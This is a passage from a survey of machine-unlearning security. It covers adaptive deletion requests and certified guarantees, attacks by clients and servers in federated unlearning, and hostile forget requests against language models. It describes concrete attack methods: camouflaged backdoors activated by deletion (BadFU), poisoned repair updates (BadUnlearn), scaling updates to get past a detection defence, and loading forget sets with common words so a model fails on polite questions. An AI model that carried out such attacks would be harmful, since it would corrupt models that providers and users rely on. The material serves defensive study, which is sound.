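The proof starts from the fact that a requester computes each request from published material. If the published material reveals little about the random bits r, then the requests u reveal little about them either. For nearly all sequences of requests and any set F of possible random bits,

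P[r ∈ F | u] ≤ e^ε′ · P[r ∈ F] + √δ′

Knowing the deletion requests barely changes the probability of any particular set of the algorithm's random choices. The requests can therefore be treated almost as if they were fixed in advance, and the proof for fixed requests applies with a small correction.

The old proof needs the coin flips to stay independent of the requests, so differential privacy is used here to limit what the output reveals about the coin flips rather than about any one person's record. In the example with 20 points, the guarantee broke when the requester learned which shard each point was in. Knowing every point from the start would have done no harm. A provider can therefore publish accurate facts about the data, as long as different coin flips would have led to nearly the same publication.

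The theorem does not apply to unmodified SISA, because SISA's shards never overlap and their contents therefore depend on each other. Gupta and colleagues instead include each record in each of the k shards independently with probability 1/k. With 20 shards, about 36% of records then end up in no shard and are not used for training, while others end up in several. Out of 50,000 records, about 16 would belong to six or more shards. A requester who knew they owned one of those records could force at least six retrainings with one deletion.

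### What the theorem costs

The bound is too loose to be useful today. γ′ is at least e^(−ε²m/2), so keeping it below 1% requires ε²m above 9.2. But α′ also grows with ε²m. If the constant that the theorem leaves unstated is 1, α′ is at least 9.2, and the guarantee would allow an outcome to be about 10,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The attack on 20 points produced a ratio of 1,024, so the guarantee would not rule it out.

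Predictions also use up a privacy allowance. If each prediction is ε₀-differentially private, the provider can answer

ε² / (8 · ε₀² · ln(1/δ))

queries before it must retrain every model with new coin flips. Take 1,000 shards, ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, which puts ε²m at 10. With ε₀ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.9, which is less than one prediction. With ε₀ = 0.001, it gives 90, but the answers are then nearly random. One simple way to make a vote private, the exponential mechanism, picks each label with probability proportional to e^(ε₀ · votes/2). With ten classes, a label that all 1,000 models voted for would win only about 15% of the time.

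Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants won't give useful parameters in most realistic settings, and hope that later work will improve them. They argue from experiments that far less noise helps in practice, but the experiments are evidence of protection against one attack, not a proof. They also warn that a provider could advertise such a guarantee while using parameters that make it nearly meaningless, and recommend that providers always publish their parameters.

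### Methods that were already safe

An adaptive requester has nothing to exploit in a deterministic method, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier, because the method makes no random choices for the requester to discover. The provider's model after a given set of deletions is the same however the requester chose them.

A method is also safe if its guarantee depends only on random bits drawn after the request arrives, since nothing published earlier can have revealed them. Many certified methods for convex models do this by finding an approximate new minimum after each deletion and adding fresh noise to it before publishing. Another safe design trains a neural network on data that nobody will ever ask to delete, then fine-tunes it on user data with a convex objective.

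Gupta and colleagues include the method of Guo and colleagues in this group, but that method adds its random term to the loss before any request, so the parameters a requester sees already depend on that term. Cianfarani and Cohen list Guo and colleagues' definition among those that give no privacy guarantee when requests depend on earlier updates. The method's certificate may therefore not cover adaptive requesters.

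### When a perfectly retrained model still reveals the deleted record

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, object to the goal of matching a retrained model. They argue that a model can match retraining exactly and still reveal a deleted record, because other people's requests may carry traces of that record.

A simple example replaces the model with a sum. The provider publishes the sum of its numbers and, after each deletion, the exact sum of the rest. The requester deletes all the negative numbers if the published sum is negative and all the positive numbers otherwise. An observer wants to know whether one deleted record was −1 or 1.

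| | The record was −1 | The record was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Requester deletes | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

The observer sees only the last row. The provider has recomputed the sum perfectly from the remaining data, but the observer knows the requester's rule and can still tell which number the deleted record was. This is possible because that record determined which others were deleted, and therefore which ones remain.

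In a less artificial version, the first model exposes a person as part of its training data. Members of that person's social group notice and ask for their own data to be deleted. Someone who sees only the later model, which lacks the group's data, can work out which group the deleted person belonged to.

The same weakness affects methods that satisfy Gupta and colleagues' definition. Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can meet a stronger, two-sided form of this definition with no error and still let an observer identify the record deleted in round i with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is more than 99% in round 10. The observer designs the requester's rule but sees only one model, published after the deletion.

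A requester can leak a record through their requests, but only because the provider had already published something that depended on the record. No later update can undo that publication, so the protection has to be in place before the deletion.

### Information that leaks a little at a time

Chourasia and Shah found another problem that arises even when requests are fixed in advance. Many methods speed up later updates by keeping unpublished partial results, which can still depend on deleted records. Even if a guarantee holds for each published model separately, the models together can reveal what these partial results contain.

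Suppose the hidden state still contains a deleted yes-or-no answer, and each release includes the result of a coin flip that lands heads 52.5% of the time if the answer was yes and 47.5% if it was no. A provider that retrained without the answer would use a fair coin. Each release alone satisfies a certificate with ε = 0.1. But an observer who counts heads could guess the answer correctly about 94% of the time after 1,000 releases, and almost always after 10,000. Chourasia and Shah prove that methods with this flaw exist for every ε above zero.

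### A definition that doesn't refer to retraining

Their alternative has two parts. The provider may not keep any hidden state that depends on the data. And its updated model must look like the output of some process that never saw the deleted record. More precisely, for every requester and every round there must be a random process π such that, for every starting dataset D_0,

R_q(updated model ‖ π(D_0 with the record replaced)) ≤ ε

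R_q is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

R_q(P ‖ Q) = 1/(q − 1) · ln E_{θ∼Q}[(P(θ)/Q(θ))^q]

The measure is zero when P and Q are identical. The number q, which is greater than 1, sets how heavily the measure counts rare outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q.

Exact sums fail this test. A process that sees only −2 and 2 cannot determine whether to output 2 or −2, because the right answer depends on the missing record. A provider that always returns the same untrained model passes, although it would fail any comparison with retraining. Chourasia and Shah consider this correct, because such a model is useless but contains no one's data. Under their definition, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was ever in the dataset has an advantage of at most √(2ε) over guessing.

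They also prove a theorem that resembles Gupta and colleagues' but requires privacy for the data. If a method satisfies the definition with ε_dd for fixed requests and is differentially private with ε_dp for the records that remain, it satisfies the definition with

ε_dd + p · ε_dp

for requesters who see up to p published models. With ε_dd = 0.01 and ε_dp = 0.1, a requester who has seen ten models raises the total to 1.01. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily as the provider publishes more. Some privacy for the remaining records is unavoidable, because Chourasia and Shah prove that without it no method can satisfy the definition against even a slightly adaptive requester.

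Their own method is noisy gradient descent. The provider trains with random noise in every step. After a deletion, it starts from the current model and takes a few more noisy steps on the remaining data. The noise protects the people still in the dataset and also gradually erases the ones who left. For convex losses, the number of steps needed for deletion is

4κ · ln(ε_dp/ε_dd)

where κ measures how unevenly the loss can curve. With κ = 10 and ε_dp ten times ε_dd, that is 92 steps, and the number doesn't depend on how many records one request removes. They also prove a version for some non-convex losses. In both cases the model pays the usual accuracy cost of differential privacy from the first day, including when nobody asks for deletion.

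### Exposing the people who stay

Deletion requests can also expose people who never made one. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* gives an example in which a dataset's median is published. The data contains ten 0s, twelve 1s and one person's secret value, either 1/4 or 3/4, so the median is 1. If an attacker who owns one of the 1s has it deleted, the median of the remaining 22 numbers (the lower of the middle two) is the secret value.

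An exact median reveals someone's value even without deletions, so a leak from it may not be due to deletion. The paper's attack that reconstructs nearly all the training data avoids this objection by using a task that a provider can perform privately once. The provider answers one batch from a long list of statistical questions about the data, and the number of marker records in the dataset determines which batch. One batch of approximate answers reveals little. An attacker who owns the markers deletes them one at a time, and every few deletions move the provider to another batch. Together, the answers are enough for the reconstruction. The attacker can fix the order of deletions in advance, so banning adaptive requests would not prevent the attack.

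The paper also criticises Chourasia and Shah's definition for ruling out services as basic as an exact sum or a public noticeboard where people can remove their own posts, and for judging each published model separately. So a provider could publish a random string of bits z and, after a deletion, publish z with its bits flipped wherever the deleted record x has a 1. Each string looks random alone, but comparing them gives x. Chourasia and Shah had deliberately excluded attackers who compare releases from before and after a deletion.

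The paper's definition protects the people who stay. It requires that an attacker could use only the first published output and the deleted records to reproduce anything they see after a series of deletions. A provider can meet this requirement by publishing one total with private noise and then subtracting each deleted value from it. The noise stays the same size however many people leave. The definition does not rule out exposing the people who leave or revealing too much in the first output.

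### What recent certified methods assume

In October 2026, five years after Gupta and colleagues' paper, Cianfarani and Cohen wrote that non-adaptive definitions "remain popular in the literature". Two certified methods from the autumn of 2026 use such definitions.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies long sequences of deletions from regularised models, such as logistic regression, whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of records. Its method updates the model with Newton steps, as Guo and colleagues do, and adds fresh noise before each release. The strictest version addresses both weaknesses that fixed requests leave open, because it keeps no unpublished model and its certificate covers the whole sequence of releases together. It needs only three Newton steps per deletion. But the proof assumes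 that the order of deletions is fixed independently of the data, and the paper leaves adaptive requests to future work. According to Shang and colleagues, two related papers from 2025, by Zou and colleagues and by Pandey and colleagues, certify only a single batch of deletions. Even a single batch can depend on the first published model.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, make the stronger assumption that requests are independent both of the published models and of each other. They chose this restriction knowingly, citing the problems that Gupta and colleagues and Chourasia and Shah had found. This assumption lets them keep the work per request constant. Most methods compare the current model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far, so the noise or the computation tends to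 grow with every request. Benarroch and colleagues instead compare it with the model that the same updates would have produced if the current group of records, and no others, had never been there. On handwritten digits, 51 update steps per request kept accuracy at 87.4% over 100 requests, compared with 88.3% for retraining.

| Method | Requests that the proof covers | Kept besides the data | Models covered |
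|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Fixed in advance | Shards and their models | Any |
| Gupta and colleagues | Adaptive | Shards and their models, behind private predictions | Any |
| Chourasia and Shah | Adaptive, for a limited number of releases | Published model | Smooth losses, convex or bounded |
| Benarroch and colleagues | Fixed in advance and independent of each other | Published model | Smooth, strongly convex |
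| Shang and colleagues | Fixed in advance | Published model, or an unpublished one in a weaker version | Strongly convex, regularised |

Benarroch and colleagues also measured leakage when deletion requests depend on each other. They created a user with 16 identical copies of one mislabelled image, then had the copies deleted either in one request or in several consecutive requests that the provider certified separately. An attacker examined the final model to try to tell whether the user had ever been in the training data. The certificate allowed leakage of up to 0.30 on their scale. Measured leakage was 0.15 with one request, 0.36 with two, 0.56 with four and 0.91 with eight, about three times the certified limit, even though every request had a valid certificate. For an ordinary user, leakage never rose above 0.14, so the failure appears only for unusual records of the kind an attacker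 would design.

The remedy is to treat dependent requests as one group and certify them together. A provider can do this for requests from one account, but has no obvious way to know that several accounts belong to the same person, or that one user left because another did.

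## How can clients or servers abuse unlearning in federated learning?

In federated learning, several clients train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it further on its own records, and the server combines the results into a new model. The usual method, FedAvg, averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more records. The clients may be a large number of phones or a few organisations such as hospitals and banks. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) gives Google's keyboard predictions and a network of US cancer centres as examples.

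Federated learning makes deletion harder. The server never receives the records, so it cannot inspect a forget set or compare it with stored hashes of the training data. Each client's data also affects the other clients' updates, because every round starts from a model that all of them helped train. To retrain from scratch, the server needs all the remaining clients to take part again.

Most federated unlearning methods rely on saved updates or on computation by the clients, and a dishonest client can falsify any step it does itself. FedEraser keeps updates from the original training and has the remaining clients correct them with a shorter round of training. KNOT groups the clients into clusters to limit how many must retrain. In FedU, the client that wants its data deleted estimates the data's influence and subtracts it from its own update. SIFU, a certified method, returns to a point in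 training when the client being forgotten had had little effect, adds noise and continues from there.

### Making the model misjudge one person

*FedMUA* describes several banks that train a credit-rating model together. One of them wants the model to give a low rating to a rival bank's customer, who currently has a high one. The attacking bank knows the customer's features but has none of the rival's training data. It proceeds in three steps:

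1. It finds the records in its own data that most help the model to classify the customer correctly.
2. It changes the features of those records to resemble the customer's.
3. It unlearns the altered records locally and sends the resulting update to the server, which merges it into the shared model.

For the first step, the bank uses an influence function, as the attacker in UBA-Inf does:

I(z, z_t) = −∇ℓ(z_t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

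Here z is one of the bank's records, z_t is the target customer, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the bank's data. If the value is negative, giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on the target, so z helps the model predict the target correctly. The bank takes the records with the most negative values and keeps only those that share a label, because records from different classes would shift the model in different directions.

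Unlearning these records unaltered has little effect, since the other clients' updates dilute the change. In the second step, the bank therefore replaces each record x with x′ = x − δ, which must lie close to the target x_t. The size of δ is limited to ε. The largest ε tested was the full distance between the record and the target, which allows the bank to turn the record into a copy of the target. Unlearning such records removes what the model learned about people like the customer.

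The researchers call this a black-box attack because the bank knows nothing about the other clients' data or local models. But the server sends every client the global model in each round, so the bank knows far more than an outsider who can only send queries.

In the main tests, two malicious clients, out of 20 under FedEraser and 10 under KNOT, asked to unlearn 0.3% of the training data. The table shows how often the model misclassified the target, averaged over both methods and four ways of combining updates. The last column shows the result after the defence described below.

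| Dataset | Ordinary unlearning | Attack, clients have similar data | Attack, clients have different data | Attack with defence, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8% | 91% | 70% | 35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| Credit Score | 1% | 55% | not tested | not tested |

Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 2 percentage points, so the rival bank would see little wrong with the model. On Credit Score, the dataset closest to the banking example, the attack worked only 55% of the time, and the model's accuracy before the attack was about 56%.

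Three of the four ways of combining updates are meant to resist malicious clients, but none of the three weakened the attack much. Median uses the middle value of each parameter, trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks the single update closest to most of the others.

The number of attackers mattered more. With one attacker among 20 clients, the attack succeeded just over 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 10% of the time on MNIST. With four, it succeeded about 80% of the time in most settings. When the two attackers made up about 3% of the clients, the success rate dropped sharply. The attack is therefore a bigger threat to systems with few clients, such as a small group of banks, than to systems with many, such as a network of phones.

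### How an attacker could get past the defence

The malicious clients' updates were generally larger than the honest ones in the early rounds, and the defence in *FedMUA* uses this difference. The server measures the size of each client's update, treats updates above the upper quartile as malicious and multiplies them by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.1, which was used for the success rates in the last column of the table, the attack still worked more than half the time on CIFAR-10.

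Taken literally, this rule flags a quarter of the clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. With 20 clients and two attackers, the server would flag five clients, at least three of them honest. If one of the honest clients was carrying out a genuine deletion, shrinking its update to a tenth of its size could leave most of the deleted data's influence in the model.

The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could cancel the fixed factor by sending an update ten times as large, which the server would shrink to the intended size. The server can prevent this by capping the size of every update instead of scaling it by a fixed factor.

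An attacker could try to stay under a cap by altering the records less. With ε at 60% of its highest value, the attack still succeeded 60% to 90% of the time, but the researchers did not report how much smaller the updates became. Attackers who control more than a quarter of the clients could also raise the quartile by all sending large updates. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) reports that coordinated clients severely degraded a model during ordinary federated training while detectors classified them as benign.

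### A backdoor that one client can activate

In *BadFU*, one client trains on poisoned data that creates a backdoor and camouflage data that cancels it, and later asks for the camouflage to be deleted. The attack does not need a false update or invented records.

The client uses the simplest kind of camouflage, correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. It does not craft them by matching gradients, because its local model changes every round and fixed images could not keep matching it. Averaging the client's updates with honest ones also helps hide the backdoor during training.

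In the experiments, one of five clients was malicious and added the trigger to 850 CIFAR images or 1,000 MNIST images, less than 1.7% of all the training data. The table gives the attack success rate for a small patch trigger.

| Dataset and network | Unlearning method | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | Retraining | 24.1% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, simple network | FedEraser | 24.1% | 90.4% |
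| MNIST, simple network | FedU | 24.1% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Retraining | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FedEraser | 21.6% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIFU | 14.7% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Retraining | 11.3% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | FedEraser | 11.3% | 49.2% |

Honest deletion requests from other clients did not activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, such a request lowered the backdoor's success rate from 21.6% to 10.2%. The camouflage was weaker on CIFAR-100. When the malicious client used equal amounts of poison and camouflage, the trigger worked 39.6% of the time before deletion. Doubling the camouflage reduced this to 26.8%.

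Median and trimmed mean aggregation made the attack harder to notice. The trigger worked on only 6.6% and 7.2% of CIFAR-10 inputs, respectively, before deletion, but on 96.3% and 77.0% afterwards. Neural Cleanse did not help either, as it wrongly flagged a class in a clean federated model and missed an ordinary backdoor that had no camouflage. The researchers did not report running it after the deletion, when the backdoor was active.

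One proposed defense is for the server to compare the data in a deletion request with the rest of the training data. In federated learning the server has neither, so clients would have to reveal information that the system is designed to protect. Scanning the model after each deletion, which catches some backdoors in centralized services, would need a detector that works on federated models.

The success of this attack seems to conflict with a result in *FedMUA*, which adapted Di and colleagues' camouflage attack to federated learning and found that it mostly failed, but the settings differ. The malicious client in *BadFU* was one of only five and held most of the examples of the target class, so it had unusual influence over the target label. *BadFU* acknowledges that a system with many clients would require stronger poison.

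### Deleting a copy of the shared model

Some servers handle an unlearning request by deleting everything the client has contributed. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such servers. In each round, a client sends back the global model it has just received, and after training it asks the server to unlearn all its updates. Those updates are copies of the global model, so removing them can also remove what the model learned from other clients.

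A client can disguise its copy of the global model in case the server looks for copies. The client trains a new model from random parameters to give the same outputs as the global model while keeping its parameters as different as possible. It matches the internal signals of only a few layers, because matching every layer would make the copy easier to recognise.

This attack depends on an approximate method such as gradient ascent. If the server retrained without the client, the new model would relearn almost everything from the other clients.

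### Poisoning the repair

Servers also use unlearning to remove the influence of clients they have caught poisoning the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this process. The attack relies on some malicious clients having escaped detection by behaving honestly during training.

Their main target, FedRecover, starts a new model and repeats the training rounds. The server estimates most of the updates from saved ones, but sometimes asks clients to compute the real update. The undetected clients answer these requests with

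g = w + ε · ψ, where ψ = −sign(w)

In this attack, called BadUnlearn, the attacker tries to undo the repair by adjusting ε to keep the repaired model as close as possible to w, the old poisoned model.

The tests used MNIST and 100 clients. The server had caught and removed 20 of them, and 20% of the remaining 80 were malicious. The table shows error rates on test images. UnlearnGuard, Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, has one version that checks distance and another that checks direction.

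| How the server combines updates | Poisoned model | Retraining without the caught clients | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (distance), BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (direction), BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 23% | 5% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 7% | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 6% | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

BadUnlearn left the model produced by FedRecover with roughly the same error rate as the poisoned model. The attack worked almost as well when the attackers knew neither the other clients' updates nor how the server combined them. When the original attack was a backdoor, BadUnlearn restored it if the server used simple averaging. The backdoor then worked 98% of the time, compared with at most 3% when the server used median or trimmed mean.

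Like FedRecover, UnlearnGuard estimates each client's update, but it checks the estimate before using it. The distance version accepts an estimate if it is no further from the client's recent saved updates than those updates are from each other. Otherwise, the server asks the client for the real update. The direction version instead uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two updates point the same way, and then rescales the estimate to the usual size.

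Wang and colleagues' printed condition for the direction version accepts an estimate if its similarity to the saved updates is at most the highest similarity among those updates. The condition allows an update to be compared with itself, which gives the maximum similarity of 1, so every estimate passes. If the experiments used this condition, the server stopped asking clients for updates after the first five of 2,000 rounds. In that case, the attackers had almost no chance to interfere, and the good results came from ignoring the clients rather than from the direction check.

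UnlearnGuard kept error rates between 5% and 16% even against an attacker who knew its rules. But both versions rely on the saved updates being clean, and those updates would include any poison that a client sent undetected during training. The accompanying proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the server caught every malicious client. It also assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. The saved updates took up to 200 gigabytes for a small network on MNIST, the only dataset the researchers tested.

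A server can repair a poisoned model without the clients' help if it has some trustworthy data of its own. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), the server builds the correction from saved updates and a small clean dataset.

### Triggering unlearning again and again

Clients can also disrupt training by making the server unlearn so often that the model never converges. Repeated deletions in a central service mainly use up the provider's computing time, but in federated learning the remaining clients also have to do extra training on their own machines and wait for a usable model.

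*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rate limit against this attack. Once the server detects a malicious client, it compares the average update from honest clients with the average from malicious ones, sets to zero the important parameters on which the two averages differ most, and has the honest clients train for a few more rounds. In tests with up to 20 clients, recovery took one to four rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining from scratch.

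A rate limit sets a minimum number of rounds between unlearning operations, for example ten. If the server detects more malicious clients before then, it removes their influence together in the next operation. With a limit of ten rounds and a recovery time of four, the model would spend at most 40% of its rounds recovering. A server that retrained from scratch for 19 rounds after every request would need a much longer interval, because it would never finish if requests arrived every 15 rounds.

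The drawback of this protection is that the server leaves the influence of newly detected attackers in the model until the limit expires. An attacker with two clients could let the server catch the first and then poison the model with the second. Romandini and colleagues base their claim of resistance on the existence of the limit, and report no experiment in which clients repeatedly triggered unlearning.

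In this system, an attacker has to sacrifice a client to trigger each unlearning operation. An attacker can more easily keep a server busy if it acts on every deletion request, because one client can ask for its records to be deleted one at a time. The server could apply the same limit and process these requests together. Under the GDPR it normally has a month to respond, so it can wait ten rounds if the rounds are short enough.

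### What a malicious server can do

The simplest way for a server to abuse unlearning is to skip the deletion and claim it was done. Nguyen and colleagues argue that clients have no reliable way to tell, since a server can fabricate the test results it shows them. They do not demonstrate this deception in an experiment.

*VeriFi* (2022) lets a client that is leaving check whether the server has unlearned its data. The client marks some of its data, announces that it is leaving, and tests over the next few rounds whether the model still responds to the marks. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) uses fingerprints for a similar purpose. But the server chooses which model each client receives, so it could send the unlearned model only to the leaving client and keep the old one for everyone else. Clients could catch this by comparing hashes of the models they receive.

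A dishonest client can use the same kind of check to accuse an honest server. In an attack by Ye and colleagues, the attacker copies part of another person's data, including a trigger, and then requests deletion of the copy. In a test without federated learning, the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time after the provider had retrained from scratch without the copy, because the original was still in the training data. The attacker could then claim that the provider had never deleted anything.

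Proofs of the computation itself are stronger evidence than tests of the model. Nguyen and colleagues compare three kinds:

- Cryptographic proofs can show that the server ran the agreed unlearning algorithm, but they are slow and large for big models.
- Secure hardware is faster and can confirm that the right program was loaded, though not that it ran to the end without interference. Most such hardware also has too little memory for a large model.
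- A shared ledger makes it hard to change the record of what happened, but does not prove that the recorded steps were correct.

A server can also alter the model while it claims to be unlearning. It could remove contributions from clients that never asked to leave, or add behaviour of its own. It could do this in any training round, but a deletion gives it an excuse for an unexpected change in the model. If clients are paid according to what they contribute, the remaining ones also have a reason to demand proof that their contributions are intact. As with skipped deletions, this risk follows from the server's role, and these researchers did not demonstrate it.

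### Learning about the deleted data

Experiments show that unlearning can reveal the data a client wants removed. *DRAUN* (2025) shows how a malicious server can reconstruct deleted records from the client's unlearning update without knowing which algorithm the client used. *DRAGD* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them by comparing gradients from before and after the deletion. Evidence of unlearning can also leak data. In *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025), auditors reconstructed deleted records from gradient differences that clients had supplied as proof. The paper proposes a way to disguise these differences while keeping them useful for checking.

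Other clients may also be able to spy on deleted data. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) describes a client that sends the server invented data summaries before and after someone else's deletion and watches how the model responds. The attack works only if no other client updates the model during the probing. A server that checks who owns the data can reject the invented summaries, but the client can still learn something by adding genuine data. To limit that, the server would have to publish the model less often, group its responses or add noise.

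## What can hostile forget requests do to a language model?

Language models are more exposed to hostile requests than most other models, because the requester often writes the text that the provider unlearns. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in which a user submits text and the provider fine-tunes the model on it (trains the finished model further on a small dataset). Most unlearning methods, such as gradient difference, combine a loss that makes the model forget with one that protects the retain set, and they differ mainly in the forgetting loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent that weakens as the model moves away from its original answers. IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know". Representation methods such as RMU scramble the model's internal signals on the forget set.

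As in the Microsoft study, these updates mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the main methods and found none that produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that the model's internal signals still contain the knowledge after it has disappeared from the answers.

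Retraining a large language model just to check the result of unlearning is not feasible. Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on facts about invented authors, so researchers can also fine-tune a comparison model without some of those facts. A provider handling a real request has no comparison model, so it cannot easily tell deliberate damage from the ordinary side effects of unlearning.

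### Words that become triggers by accident

Unlearning can create something like a backdoor even when the request is honest. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, explain this with the loss that RMU minimises:

α_f · ‖z_f − c·u‖² + α_r · ‖z_r − z_ref‖²

Here z_f and z_r are the model's internal signals on forget and retain text, z_ref is the original model's signals on the retain text, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push in that direction, and the two α values weight the terms. Training ties the words of the forget set to a random internal state, much as backdoor poisoning ties a trigger to a label. If one of those words later appears in an unrelated question, it shifts the model's internal state partway toward the random one.

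In one experiment, researchers removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge, and replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set, leaving the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 23.3% on average across three representation methods and by 43.3% across six preference methods such as NPO. With the worst method, it fell by 58.4%, to about the level of guessing. Among the representation methods, stronger unlearning (a larger c) reduced accuracy further.

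Their remedy adds small random noise to z_ref during training, so that the model gets used to slightly disturbed signals. It recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for representation methods and 51.7% for preference methods, with individual methods ranging from 18.5% to 91.4%. Scores on eight other tests mostly changed by less than a point. The accompanying theorem gives only a weak guarantee, because its probability that the noise cancels a trigger's effect is at most one half.

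An honest request can also cause harm if it asks a model to forget text it has barely learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that forgetting such text can damage knowledge the model should keep, for no benefit, much as forgetting an invented image can damage a classifier.

### Loading a request with common words

Ren and colleagues turned the accidental trigger into an attack. Gradient ascent on a text x₁, …, x_T minimises

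L_f = Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

which lowers the probability of every word given the words before it. Take the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988", about an invented book. When the model predicts "Watermelon", it has seen only "The author of", so the update links those three ordinary words to forgetting. Nothing in the loss separates words that identify the secret from words that merely surround it.

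An attacker can therefore choose common words and make them more frequent in the forget set. Ren and colleagues rephrased about a third of the TOFU questions to include "please", which made up 2.13% of the resulting text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with requests to forget 5% or 10% of the TOFU data. The table shows the results at 10%, measured by ROUGE-L recall on questions unrelated to the request. ROUGE-L recall is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in order.

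| Model and method | Plain questions, honest request | Plain questions, loaded request | "Please" questions, honest request | "Please" questions, loaded request | "Please" questions, loaded request with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| Llama, IDK | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
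| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

A provider that tested the updated model on plainly worded questions would see almost no difference between the effects of an honest request and a hostile one. After a hostile request, however, users who worded their questions politely would get a nearly useless model. IDK was also vulnerable even though it does not use gradient ascent, so replacing gradient ascent does not solve the problem.

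Honest requests alone lowered the model's scores. Llama scored 0.940 on the plain questions before any unlearning, and it lost about a fifth of that even with the best method in the table. A provider might refuse to deploy such an update regardless of who sent the request. The attack was also weaker with less data. At 5%, Llama with NPO still scored 0.552 on "please" questions.

The attack still worked when Ren and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. With gradient difference, the model scored 0.093 on "please" questions and 0.354 on the material it was supposed to forget. Stopping the update early would not help, since both kinds of failure began between the 10th and 20th training steps.

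Their defence, scope-aware unlearning, puts a prompt from the forget set in front of an ordinary question and trains the model to answer the question anyway:

L_u + η · E[L_train(y | x_f ⊕ x_r)]

L_u is the original unlearning loss, ⊕ joins the two prompts, y is the right answer to the ordinary question, and η sets the strength of the added term. The provider doesn't need to know which words the attacker chose. On Llama, adding the term restored the scores to at least the level after an honest request. On Mistral it recovered much less, and the plain-question score with NPO fell from 0.584 to 0.438. The term can also weaken forgetting. With gradient difference on Llama, the score on the forgotten material rose from 0.008 to 0.199.

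Two standard defences against poisoned training data did worse. Discarding the texts with the highest loss left the average score on "please" questions at 0.336 for Llama and 0.181 for Mistral, probably because the added words look natural. Further fine-tuning on unrelated data gave Llama a higher score, 0.537, but also brought back some of the forgotten material.

### Wrong answers with plausible reasoning

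Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help readers catch mistakes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, designed forget requests that corrupt both the reasoning and the answer. They choose training records whose unlearning gradient points in the direction of the change they want, a method others have used to craft poisoned data for image models.

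Long reasoning weakens this signal by spreading it across many words. An early version of the attack flipped the answer but left reasoning that supported the correct answer, which a reader would notice. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term that favours a few influential words, such as "excellent" when the attacker wants the model to judge a negative film review as positive.

One study tested two Skywork reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 20 target texts from SST-2, a set of film review sentences. The forget requests covered 1% to 5% of the training data, and the provider used gradient ascent to unlearn that data. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and a separate model judged the reasoning coherent with it. When the attacker could add 20 optimised tokens (word fragments) to each text, one of the attacks succeeded three times as often as random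 additions did with requests covering 5% of the data. Attacks that only chose among unaltered records worked less well.

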